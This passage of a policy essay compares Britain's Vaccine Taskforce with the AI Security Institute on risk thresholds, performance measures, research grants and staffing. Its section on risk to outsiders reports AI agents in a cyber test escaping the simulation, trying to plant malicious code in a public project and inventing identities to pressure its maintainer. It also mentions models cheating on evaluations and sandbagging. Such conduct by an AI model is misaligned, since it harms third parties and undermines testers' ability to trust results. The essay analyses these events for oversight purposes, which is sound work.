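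AISI's directors expressed this uncertainty to Andy Burnham, who had become Prime Minister in July 2026, in a letter of 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their judgement that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They added that there is "no reliable evidence" that these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

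The letter also says that AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement have come much closer in recent months, because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. Its main conclusion is that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The directors believe this but say they are highly uncertain.

That is probably a fair statement of the evidence, but it is very different advice from the Pfizer/BioNTech result. A minister who read "95%" in December 2020 knew the vaccine had passed its trial and that the next job was to distribute it. Burnham learned that a serious danger might be approaching and that the available methods could not determine whether it was.

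### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the moon could not solve the problems of its poor city districts, such as bad schools. The moon landing was a goal that everyone could recognise, engineers had a good idea of how to achieve it, and few people stood to lose much if they succeeded. In the poor districts, people disagreed about what to aim for, and often nobody knew what would work.

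Nelson returned to the question in 2008 with Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy. *Three rules for technological fixes* compares vaccination with teaching children to read. A vaccine works much the same way in any competent clinic, while the success of a reading method depends on the teacher, the child and the school. Educators also still argue about which reading method is best. One of the paper's rules is that technology is likely to solve a social problem only if people can judge its effects by criteria that few dispute.

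By this rule, building a cyber range suits a mission, because engineers can agree on whether the network works and whether a model has broken into it. Deciding whether the model is safe enough to release is much closer to the problem of Nelson's poor districts. Developers, security officials and people who want freely available models would weigh the benefits and dangers differently, and some of them have a lot of money at stake. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, and the first is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks.

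For now, developers mostly write their own thresholds. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber security, the highest level in its safety framework. According to Thesis9, one criterion for that level is that a model given only a general goal can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target. AISI concluded that Zero Energy supported the rating. OpenAI, which had set the threshold, also chose the consequence. It then released the model with tighter safeguards and extra checks on people who wanted fuller access.

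The FDA's 50% minimum for vaccine efficacy was a decision. If the minimum had been 70%, the Oxford vaccine's result for two full doses would have failed, and Britain's vaccination programme would have looked very different. A government could make a similar decision about AI. It might decide, for example, that no model should go on general sale if testers can get it to complete a range like Zero Energy with the model's safeguards on.

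Such a rule would be harder to justify than the FDA's. Halving the risk of illness clearly helps hospitals, and a regulator can estimate how many cases it would prevent. Nobody can yet convert 12 successes in 12 attempts on a simulated network into an estimate of real attacks. AISI says its evidence does not show how well these capabilities would work against defended, real-world systems. Even so, a rough threshold could settle some disputes, as the 62% result did for the Oxford vaccine. What is missing is largely a political decision, which a taskforce of technical experts could inform but should not make.

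### Visible work and invisible results

In *Bureaucracy*, published in 1989, the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted public agencies by what their managers can observe. He distinguished outputs, which are the work that staff do from day to day, from outcomes, which are the changes in the world that follow from it. This gives four types of agency:

| | Managers can see the outcomes | Managers cannot see the outcomes |
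|---|---|---|
| **Managers can see the work** | Production agency, such as a tax office | Procedural agency, such as an army in peacetime |
| **Managers cannot see the work** | Craft agency, such as an army at war | Coping agency, such as a police force |

The VTF was close to a production agency, at least for its first objective. Its leaders could see the contracts staff negotiated and count the doses that arrived. AISI is closer to a peacetime army, whose officers can inspect every exercise and piece of equipment but find out whether the training works only when a war begins.

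If AISI reports a weakness, the developer repairs it and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether there would have been an attack otherwise. The developer might also have found the weakness itself. Vaccine researchers could answer this sort of question with a placebo group, but AISI has no control group. Testers can measure some intermediate results, such as whether a repair holds when they try to exploit the weakness again. These results are useful, but they don't show whether any harm was prevented.

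Wilson thought procedural agencies tend to become preoccupied with how staff do their jobs, because managers have little else to judge. At AISI, staff could end up running every test exactly as the manual prescribes after the test has stopped being informative. There is little sign of this so far, since the institute keeps replacing its tests and openly discusses their faults. But it does measure itself partly by what it produces. The first of the ten achievements it listed for 2025 was publishing its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Any research body might do the same, and the report was useful, but a minister cannot judge from a list of publications whether the country is safer.

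### Jobs that can end

An evaluator without a final endpoint can still take on smaller jobs that have one. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, within 11 days. Once weights are public, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take them back. Governments therefore had a clear question, how capable the model was at cyber tasks, and needed the answer by a particular day. The British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models.

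The AI Security Institute has also run a two-week sprint in which its engineers used several frontier models to look for security mistakes in a trial copy of its research platform. The engineers found and fixed several real mistakes. The Zero Energy test of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days and finished four days before OpenAI published the model's safety documentation.

Jobs like these give an evaluator much of what an endpoint gave the VTF. Staff know what to do first and when they have finished, and a manager can see when a date is missed. An evaluator could also borrow the trial's rule for giving up, by deciding in advance to retire a test once the best model passes it in, for example, nine runs out of ten. Staff would then be less likely to keep defending an old test because they had spent months on it.

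Clear endpoints help an AI evaluator only up to a point. Buying enough doses of an approved vaccine brought the VTF measurably closer to finishing, whereas AISI staff had to start planning a replacement for Zero Energy within days of completing it. Short deadlines also favour work that can be done quickly. An institute that planned only in sprints would probably put off learning to detect sandbagging, which may take years and has no obvious delivery date, even though the value of every other result depends on it.

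### Measures and how staff could game them

Turnaround time is the simplest thing to measure. A government could count the days from when a developer gives access to when officials have a usable report. Speed matters because results go out of date, and a late report on an open-weight model may be worthless.

The easiest way to cheat would be to test less. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its cyber ranges, 40 times the limit it uses for its shorter tasks, and finds that models would probably keep improving beyond that. An institute under pressure to report in five days could cut the limit, finish on time and underestimate how dangerous the model is. Staff could also start the clock late, or label every result "preliminary". Publishing the token limit and the number of attempts with each turnaround time would make cuts in testing easier to catch.

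Counting defects found and fixed is closer to what ministers want. The evaluator would count weaknesses that it reported to a developer and could no longer exploit when it tried again. But a team could fill its quota by attacking weak targets, since the AI Security Institute has found a way around every system's safeguards and open-weight models are especially easy to attack. It could also report one flaw as five. A developer might inflate the count too, by blocking the exact wording of an attack without fixing the underlying weakness.

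The number of expert hours needed to break a system is harder to inflate with trivial finds. It also fits the AI Security Institute's best evidence of progress, the rise in attack time from 10 minutes to seven hours. Staff would still have an incentive to work slowly on the second attack, so a different team should repeat it. Even a real rise would not prove that the evaluator caused it, and the institute attributes stronger safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them.

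Forecast accuracy is the most promising measure, because AISI's original mission was to minimise surprise and an organisation that predicts well is surprised less often. The usual method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

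By this standard AISI has room to improve. It expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did, and Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026. A good forecaster's revisions should go in both directions. If most of them go the same way, the forecaster could have anticipated some of the change. In fairness, AISI says the curve behind its doubling times is not a prediction, and almost everyone in the field had trouble keeping up.

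Forecasters can protect their scores by choosing easy questions or by being vague. Nobody could score the November letter, because it says that capabilities "could" outpace control and gives no date or probability. That wording may have been right for a letter to a Prime Minister, but it can't be used to check the institute's judgement later. AISI's finding that recent open-weight models match the cyber skills of closed models from four to seven months earlier would be a better basis for a forecast. The institute could give a probability that an open model will match GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy by a certain month, and then run the test.

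Someone outside the institute should choose at least some of the questions, so that staff aren't judged only on questions they chose themselves. Even then, a government would need dozens of resolved forecasts to distinguish skill from luck, and collecting them would probably take a year or more. By comparison, the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine trial went from its first injections to a final result in under four months.

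## Portfolio bets and willingness to take risks

By the summer of 2020 the VTF knew what a successful vaccine would look like, but not which candidate would become one. So it bought several and expected to waste some of the money. An AI evaluator also has to commit money and staff before it knows what will work, and could likewise back several approaches. This suits research into new testing methods, but it suits the testing itself less well, because an evaluator can catch most of a model's dangers and still miss the one that matters most. A test that goes wrong can also hurt people who never agreed to take part.

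### How the VTF chose its vaccines

In *Coronavirus*, an interview that the Science Museum published in early 2021, Roger Highfield asked Bingham how she had known which vaccines to back. She said it was much like her usual work in venture capital. Her team had contacts at almost every vaccine company and asked each one for its data, which mostly came from laboratory and animal studies. The team dropped companies early if they had no way to make their vaccine quickly and in bulk. It also wanted candidates that could enter human trials during 2020. It preferred British production but did not require it, and it gave some weight to a record of bringing products to market, although Novavax and Moderna had none.

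The VTF could give delivery dates more weight than good data. Moderna's early results were strong, but its main supply chain was in the United States, and the VTF expected Moderna's doses up to four months after Pfizer's. The end-of-year report lists 40 million doses from Pfizer/BioNTech and 7 million from Moderna (UK Vaccine Taskforce, 2020).

The seven vaccines were of four types. Adenovirus vaccines use a harmless virus to carry the gene for the spike, the protein the coronavirus uses to enter human cells. The mRNA vaccines use tiny droplets of fat to carry instructions for making the spike. Protein vaccines contain a version of the spike, plus an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Whole-virus vaccines contain coronavirus inactivated so that it cannot cause infection.

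Bingham described the result as a mixture of "highly risky but more advanced vaccines and less risky but less advanced vaccines". Regulators had never approved an mRNA vaccine, for example, but the candidates were already well into human trials. Protein and whole-virus vaccines had a long safety record but would take longer to be ready.

| Vaccine | Type | Doses ordered by December 2020 | What became of it in Britain |
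|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | 40 million | Approval in December 2020; a main vaccine of 2021 and of later boosters |
| Oxford/AstraZeneca | Adenovirus | 100 million | Approval in December 2020; a main vaccine of 2021, with little use as a booster |
| Moderna | mRNA | 7 million | Approval in January 2021; in use from April 2021 |
| Janssen | Adenovirus | 30 million | Approval in May 2021; no part in the national campaign |
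| Novavax | Protein | 60 million | Approval in February 2022; very little use |
| Valneva | Whole virus | 60 million | Cancellation of the contract in September 2021; approval in April 2022; no part in the campaign |
| GSK/Sanofi | Protein | 60 million | Disappointing early trial and a long delay; approval in December 2022; boosters for older people in spring 2023 |

These orders add up to 357 million doses, 10 million short of the final total because Britain ordered more from Moderna in January 2021.

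Regulators eventually approved all seven, but only three reached the British public in 2021. The other four were mostly insurance that the country turned out not to need. Having a choice of vaccines did help in spring 2021, when regulators linked the AstraZeneca vaccine to a rare and sometimes fatal blood-clotting disorder. The government's vaccine advisers recommended that adults under 30, and a month later those under 40, have a different one where possible. Britain could follow that advice without stopping its campaign because it already had supplies from Pfizer and Moderna.

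The VTF chose an eighth vaccine, CureVac's, soon after Bingham left. She told Highfield that it looked attractive because it needed less extreme cold than the other mRNA vaccines and the company could adapt it quickly to new variants. The vaccine failed its trial a few months later. Even an experienced investor could misjudge a candidate that looked fairly safe because Pfizer and Moderna had already succeeded with mRNA.

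### Paying before the results

Government departments normally invite suppliers to compete for a contract. The VTF could not do this, because each of the unproven products it wanted could come from only one company. Britain was also a smaller customer than the United States or the European Union, so it had to offer companies something besides a large order.

The VTF could offer companies money before trial results were known because the Treasury had agreed to put it at risk. The government helped pay for Valneva to expand a factory in Livingston, Scotland, which was meant to produce up to 200 million doses a year. When the VTF reported in December 2020, Valneva had not yet tested its vaccine in people. Britain cancelled the order nine months later. A buyer who insures against several possible failures should expect to pay for some things it never uses, even if ordinary procurement standards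 would make this an embarrassing failure.

The VTF also tried to improve its candidates' chances after backing them, which a government can do if it has good hospitals and a large pool of volunteers. It offered Novavax help with a large British trial and found many of the volunteers through its national registry. The company enrolled 15,000 people by the end of November 2020, ahead of schedule. According to Bingham, the British trial finished before Novavax's American one had started, and it showed 89% efficacy.

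Operation Warp Speed chose six vaccines, two each of the adenovirus, mRNA and protein types. Its leaders, Moncef Slaoui and Matthew Hepburn, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020 that they wanted candidates that could enter large trials that year and be produced in very large quantities by mid-2021. The government paid companies to start manufacturing while the trials were still running. This risked paying for worthless doses if a trial failed, but it meant that months of production would already be complete if the trial succeeded.

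The American bets did less well than the British ones. US regulators authorised the Pfizer/BioNTech and Moderna vaccines in December 2020 and Janssen's in February 2021. They did not authorise Novavax's, which had an agreement worth $1.6 billion, until July 2022. AstraZeneca and Sanofi never got American authorisation, despite agreements worth up to about $1.2 billion and $2.1 billion respectively. These losses were large, but they were small compared with the trillions of dollars Congress was spending on pandemic relief, and the successful vaccines easily justified them.

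### How many candidates to fund

The case for buying several vaccines is partly simple arithmetic. Suppose that each of *n* candidates succeeds with probability *p*, and that one candidate's result has no bearing on another's. A single candidate fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.2 and n is 7, the chance is 1 − 0.8^7, or about 79%. These numbers and the probabilities in the examples below are illustrative.

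Each additional candidate raises the chance of getting a vaccine by less than the one before. The first adds 20 percentage points, the seventh about 5, and the twentieth only 0.3. Whether another candidate is worth funding depends on the value of a vaccine. The UK Vaccine Taskforce used an official forecast that the pandemic would cost Britain £250 billion in lost output in 2020, or £20.8 billion a month. If a vaccine avoided three months of these losses, it would be worth about £62 billion. The thirteenth candidate would then be worth about £860 million and the fourteenth about £690 million. If each candidate cost £750 million, roughly the taskforce's initial £5.2 billion divided by seven, a government should stop at 13.

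Amrita Ahuja, the Nobel laureate Michael Kremer and other economists worked out a much more careful version in *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021). In their model, a government decides how much manufacturing capacity to pay for at each vaccine candidate before the trials finish, weighing the health and economic benefits of earlier vaccination against the cost of factories that may turn out to be useless. They concluded that a buyer in a hurry should pay for capacity directly and bear most of the risk of failure, while still giving companies some reward for speed. Rich countries lose more output in each month of a pandemic, so they should back more candidates than poor ones. The model supported backing considerably more than six candidates for a country as rich as the United States.

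The model depends on estimates of how likely COVID-19 vaccines were to succeed, which nobody could check in 2020, and experts turned out to be too pessimistic. Its most useful feature may be how it handles shared failures. A candidate can fail because of its own faults, because its whole type does not work, or because no vaccine works against the disease.

A shared cause can do a lot of damage to a portfolio. Suppose there is a 30% chance that something makes all seven candidates fail, while each still has an overall chance of success of 0.2. Each must then succeed with probability 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, when the shared problem is absent. The chance of at least one success becomes:

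0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.2/0.7)^7] ≈ 0.63, or 63%

Increasing the portfolio from seven candidates to 20 would raise the chance of success from 79% to 99% without the shared cause, but with it the chance could not exceed 70% even if there were a hundred candidates.

In 2020, several things could have made the vaccines fail together. The leading vaccines all trained the immune system to recognise the spike protein. If that had been the wrong target, six of Britain's seven vaccines would probably have failed. Bingham told Highfield that the VTF included Valneva partly because its whole-virus vaccine gave the immune system other proteins to recognise.

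A less obvious shared cause of failure did affect the American programme. The government had bought vaccines from both AstraZeneca and Janssen, but part of their supply came from the same Baltimore factory, run by the contractor Emergent BioSolutions. In March 2021 it emerged that workers there had contaminated Janssen material with ingredients of the AstraZeneca vaccine, ruining up to 15 million doses. The US regulator then stopped production at the site for months.

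### Why one missed danger can be enough

Vaccine buyers need only one good result. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this sort of problem "best-shot" in his 1983 article *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*. In his example, several missile batteries defend a city against a single incoming missile. The city is safe if any one battery hits the missile.

Hirshleifer's "weakest-link" example was a low-lying island where each resident builds the part of the sea wall that crosses their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so building one section especially high doesn't help the island if a neighbour builds a low one. Hirshleifer was interested in how much people would contribute voluntarily to such projects, but the distinction is also useful for planning them.

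Finding the dangers in an AI model is closer to building the sea wall than to buying vaccines. If a model has seven serious dangers and an evaluator catches each with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance of catching all seven is 0.8^7, or 21%. By the same calculation, seven vaccines that each fail with probability 0.8 have a 21% chance of all failing, so the buyer has a 79% chance of getting at least one that works. To have a 79% chance of catching all seven dangers, the evaluator would have to catch each one about 97% of the time.

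The 21% figure makes evaluation look more hopeless than it is. An evaluator that catches six of seven dangers still gives the developer six things to fix, and some dangers are much worse than others. Developers, other testers and network defenders may also catch what it misses. The weakest-link description fits best when someone is looking for a way to cause harm, because they can use whichever opening the testers overlooked.

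Still, the difference should affect how an evaluator divides its budget. The VTF could reasonably neglect a weak candidate to put more effort into a strong one. AISI's cyber tests are probably its best-developed, so it would be a mistake to keep improving them while tests for loss of control fell behind. An evaluator also has to make its own list of dangers, and even perfect tests for those would not help with a danger nobody had thought to include.

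### Several tests for the same danger

A good reply to this argument is that an evaluator can use several different tests for each danger, so that only one of them has to succeed. If a single test catches a dangerous ability half the time, seven independent tests have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.5^7) of catching it at least once. Each danger then has its own portfolio of tests, which improves detection where it was weakest.

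More tests also produce more false alarms. If seven independent tests each have a 5% chance of flagging a harmless model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%. A developer that had to delay that many of its harmless models would soon lose patience, and in Britain it could stop sharing them.

One solution is to require two alarms before acting. With the same seven tests, the chance of two or more false alarms is about 4%, but the chance of catching a real danger falls from more than 99% to about 94%. That looks like a good tradeoff for a minor danger. For something like help with a biological weapon, a government might prefer to investigate every alarm and accept the extra work.

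As with vaccines, all of this depends on the tests failing for different reasons, and several things could make AI tests fail together. For example, too low a limit on computing power would hide abilities on every test that used that limit. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating could inflate scores on many tests at once, so a second high score might only repeat the first one's error. A sandbagging model might also underperform on every test it recognised.

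AISI has tried a portfolio approach to detecting sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. One group of researchers trained some models to sandbag, and another group tried ten methods of identifying them but could not do so reliably. The most successful method was to train a model briefly on correct examples of the task, which consistently brought out the hidden ability. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a rise in the score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. The ten bets were still sensible, because testers now know which methods to stop relying on.

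### Research grants

Research into testing methods is a best-shot problem. If one team finds a reliable way to detect sandbagging, every evaluator can use it, and the other teams' failures do little harm. If 60 independent projects each have a 5% chance of an important result, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%.

AISI has set up three main grant programmes.

The Systemic Safety Grants, which came first, support research on how AI could disrupt services such as hospitals, banks and power grids. Say's *AI Safety Institute pledges £8.5 million for research projects* reports the total sum, and the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* announced up to £200,000 each for about 20 projects. Applications opened in October 2024, and AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* named 20 winners in April 2025.

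In March 2025 the UK government announced a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on AI security, including misuse and the protection of critical systems. AISI's *Grants* page lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 per project, so the fund could support between 25 and 100 projects. AISI aims to decide on applications within about ten weeks, which is fast for a research grant.

The largest of the three is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60, at an average of £450,000 each.

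The winners' approaches are very different, as they should be in a portfolio. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable. These projects are unlikely to fail for the same reason. But most of them aim to make AI safer, and a government should not assume that they will also make it easier to test.

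It is too early to say whether the grants have worked. AISI has announced sums, winners and research plans for these programmes, but few findings by which to judge them, and some of the work may take years. To learn from the portfolio, AISI would need to publish the failures as well as the successes, including what each team tried and why it did not work. Otherwise, other researchers may repeat the same failures.

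The grants also differ from the VTF's investments in when the money arrives. The Challenge Fund normally pays researchers monthly in arrears, after they report progress against milestones, and allows one advance payment only in exceptional circumstances. A university can probably manage this, but a small non-profit with an unusual idea may struggle. This protects public money fairly well, but it may discourage some of the risky projects a portfolio ought to include.

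Continuity may be a bigger problem. In February 2026 AISI said applications for a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. It has since said on the project's website that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. The VTF could place all its bets within a few months because it needed vaccines for one disease. Research on AI testing has to keep up with new models, so one large round of grants followed by a gap is a poor substitute for smaller rounds every year.

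### Risk to money and risk to other people

When the VTF backed a vaccine, it mostly risked public money. If the vaccine failed its trial, the government lost at most what it had promised to pay, and the medicines regulator made sure that no patient received it. The taxpayers who bore the loss could vote the government out.

The VTF did recommend one project that put people at physical risk, a £33 million programme of human challenge trials in which young, healthy volunteers agreed to be infected. An ethics committee reviewed the plans, and the researchers kept the volunteers in a specialised hospital unit. In the first study, in 2021, about half the volunteers became infected and none became seriously ill. The programme started too late to help choose the first vaccines, but it showed that a government can responsibly take risks with people's health if they agree to it and the researchers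 prepare well.

In July 2026 an AISI test put people at risk without their agreement. The institute gave a cyber security challenge on a simulated network to AI agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can carry out long tasks by themselves. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, some of the agents went beyond the simulation and took harmful action against real people and organisations on the internet.

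AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being careful.

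The figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, about one in five. That rate is hard to interpret, partly because the runs were not fully independent, as one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. AISI also does not know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and some runs contained a mistake that made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to complete the task legitimately.

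AISI had accepted some of this risk deliberately. It gave the agents internet access and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off to find out the most the models could do. Other evaluators commonly did the same. AISI had judged internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and it admits it did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it on 28 July through general checks on data leaving AISI's systems.

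AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It also paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and contacted the affected parties. It plans an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during tests, and changed how it designs the tests and their environments.

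The pause left Britain without some of its most important tests for about two months, while the strongest models were improving quickly. Pausing was probably still the right decision, because the institute asks developers to take dangerous behaviour seriously and could hardly continue as before when that behaviour appeared in its own tests.

In a study published later in October of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did, AISI (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm even when a model behaves unexpectedly. This is the right standard because an evaluator's safety record depends on its worst run, whereas the VTF could succeed even if several vaccines failed. The formula that makes at least one success likely in a large portfolio also makes at least one accident likely over many test runs. If each run has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident, 1,000 runs have a 63% chance of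 at least one.

Stricter controls may make some tests less realistic, and so more likely to miss what a model could do for a criminal with an ordinary internet connection. Simulations can partly make up for this. In September AISI reported a new simulated test in which models had the opportunity to attack the software supply chain without permission. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute could therefore study much the same behaviour that had caused the July incident without putting anyone outside the institute at risk.

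The vaccine effort also differed in that the regulator, not the VTF, judged safety. AISI, which wanted the most informative test, also decided that the internet access was acceptable. METR's review should help, but it comes afterwards. For the few tests that could seriously harm outsiders, it would be better if someone who doesn't need the results had to approve the plan first.

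## Outside specialists and their conflicts of interest

The VTF could choose among unproven vaccines because it hired people who had spent decades in the drug industry. Some of them had worked for the companies it was negotiating with, owned shares in them, or had friends there. AISI needs people who know how companies build frontier AI, and many of those people have worked for a developer or may want to. Both bodies had to use such people without letting their interests affect decisions.

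### How the VTF hired

Bingham joined Vallance's expert advisory board in April 2020, and on 5 May the Health Secretary asked her to chair the taskforce. In *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham*, Bingham (2025) recalls accepting the next day on several conditions, including a direct line to the Prime Minister, a dedicated budget and a term of only six months. She took no pay and left in December.

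Bingham recruited the industry experts, while Elliott found officials who knew how to get decisions through Whitehall. Clive Dix, a biotechnology executive, volunteered as Bingham's deputy and quickly gathered a team to check the vaccine companies' claims. It included Giovanni Della Cioppa, who had run clinical development for the vaccine businesses of Novartis and GSK. Public bodies supplied the chief negotiator, the head of project management and a former diplomat.

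The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) counted the equivalent of 201.7 full-time staff at the Vaccine Taskforce (VTF) in December 2020, of whom 79.9 (about 40%) came from outside the civil service. The VTF asked its industry advisers for introductions and used the government's existing agreements with consultancies, which provided people on secondment or short placements.

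This was fast, but it meant the VTF's leaders often hired people they already knew. Bingham had backed Dix as chief executive of two of her companies. People from one industry can also overlook the same things. After a reorganisation in June 2020, Public Health England complained that the VTF's senior boards had no one with experience of running vaccinations. The health service said the VTF had consulted it regularly, but the service did not get a regular senior seat until September. An AI institute full of former laboratory researchers could similarly overlook the people who have to act on its findings, such as security teams in hospitals and banks.

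### How AISI hires

In June 2023 the technology department had one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his doctorate to join. Hogarth measured progress by the research team's total years of experience. The Frontier AI Taskforce reported more than 50 years in September and had reached 150 by 30 October. This measure is crude, since 50 people with three years each would also total 150, but it shows how quickly the team grew. The AI Security Institute's *Third progress report* reported another 23 researchers.

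Hogarth also paired outsiders with an experienced official, much as the VTF had paired Bingham with Elliott. Ollie Ilott came from the Prime Minister's private office to direct the taskforce. Hogarth wrote that persuading leading researchers to join was the hardest part of the job: "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission."

Candidates for the British civil service must normally win their posts in an open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, can grant a recruitment exception, a time-limited permission to appoint someone without a competition. Its *Exceptions* lists ten kinds, including temporary appointments and secondments. Departments can use some of them without asking the Commission, but it must approve appointments at senior grades or salaries.

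AISI approached the Civil Service Commission in 2024 because new employees at AI companies often start only a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the resulting "class approvals". These let AISI make several appointments to a defined type of role without seeking permission each time, if it holds technical and behavioural interviews and reports whom it appoints. The Commission allowed a small number of appointments at first, monitored them, and then raised the limit. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

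In this account a regulator describes its own success without saying how long AISI now takes to hire. The arrangement is still a good model for a standing body, because AISI became faster by agreeing the rules in advance and the Commission can lower the limit if AISI misuses it.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists 33 people whom departments appointed under these approvals between April and October 2025. Fifteen of them, including AISI's heads of testing and alignment and its chief information security officer, went to AISI for 24 months each. Pay Band 2 is the grade of a civil service director, but several of the 15 were engineers, who presumably qualified by salary rather than rank.

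All 15 were temporary appointees, while the other 18 people on the list were secondees. A secondee still works for the organisation that lent them and usually goes back to it. A temporary appointee works for the government, so AISI's use of temporary appointments avoids one conflict of interest.

### Whether specialists will stay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays well by civil service standards but poorly for the AI field. It had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to its job advertisement *Director AISI*, which offered a salary between £100,000 and £162,500 and a generous pension. Technical staff can receive a "technical talent allowance" on top of base pay, according to AISI's *Careers*. In 2025, AISI's technical adverts offered total pay of roughly £65,000 to £145,000, while Anthropic's American adverts for research engineers often started above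 $300,000, before shares.

Bingham could work unpaid because she had a job to return to and knew when she would go back. Lockdown had also made the purpose of the work obvious. An engineer who joins AISI gives up income for years, and possibly far more in shares if AI companies keep growing.

AISI can offer other things, such as access to unreleased models, research without pressure to make a product, and some influence over governments. These have attracted very senior people. Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, explains in *Why I joined AISI* that he moved because he thought coordination was important and under-resourced.

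Keeping such people has been harder. Rajkumar left in August 2024 (UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). The AI Security Institute's *AISI Team* listed six leaders in March 2025. By late 2026, Ilott had moved to a more senior government post, and AISI's careers page described Irving and the Oxford professor Yarin Gal as former leaders. The technology founder Henry de Zoete took over as director in summer 2026 (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked on strategy with AISI's executives for two years, left in October 2026 to run a charity (the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). Jade Leung, who arrived from OpenAI in 2023, was still there in mid-2026, though.

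Stays of two or three years seem common, though a few departures do not establish a turnover rate. If AISI's 100 technical staff each stayed for two years, it would have to hire 50 people a year to stay the same size. If they each stayed for four years, it would have to hire 25 a year.

Some turnover is useful, because a person who left a developer last month knows its current methods better than someone who left in 2023. But research on sandbagging may take longer than a two-year contract, and new staff need colleagues who remember why a test works as it does. The 15 temporary appointments will start to expire around spring 2027. One of the Commission's exceptions lets departments make suitable temporary staff permanent, so AISI should decide well before then whom it most wants to keep. Promises to stay will not be enough, as the advertisement for a director asked for three years but added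 that this was only an expectation.

At these salaries, AISI can probably get good engineers for a few years but not for a career. That can work for a permanent institute if its research managers and some of its senior testers stay much longer. The VTF never had to plan to retain staff this way because most of its outside specialists expected to leave.

### Bingham's investments and her appointment

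While she chaired the VTF, Bingham remained a managing partner of SV Health Investors, a venture capital firm. The firm managed an investment trust that traded biotechnology shares on behalf of the public. Vaccine companies were a large part of that market in 2020, and Bingham knew which of them Britain might buy from.

An official examined Kate Bingham's interests before her appointment, and the Cabinet Office approved the result. She then left the board of one company and an Oxford University advisory board. SV Health Investors agreed that its funds would not invest in COVID-19 vaccine companies while she was at the Vaccine Taskforce. The trust also stopped trading vaccine shares until 12 months after she left, even though this kept it from adjusting its holdings as the market moved.

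Such a freeze prevents a fund from trading on inside knowledge, but the fund can still profit from shares it already owns. Selling them beforehand would have resolved the conflict of interest more fully. But a forced sale could have hurt the trust's other investors, who had no part in her decision to join the government.

Much of the criticism concerned how Bingham got the job. There was no open selection, she had been at university with Boris Johnson, and her husband, Jesse Norman, was a Treasury minister. She says she and Johnson were not very close, and Norman was not on the panel of ministers that approved the VTF's contracts. Newspapers also criticised her in November 2020 over about £670,000 the VTF had spent on public relations consultants.

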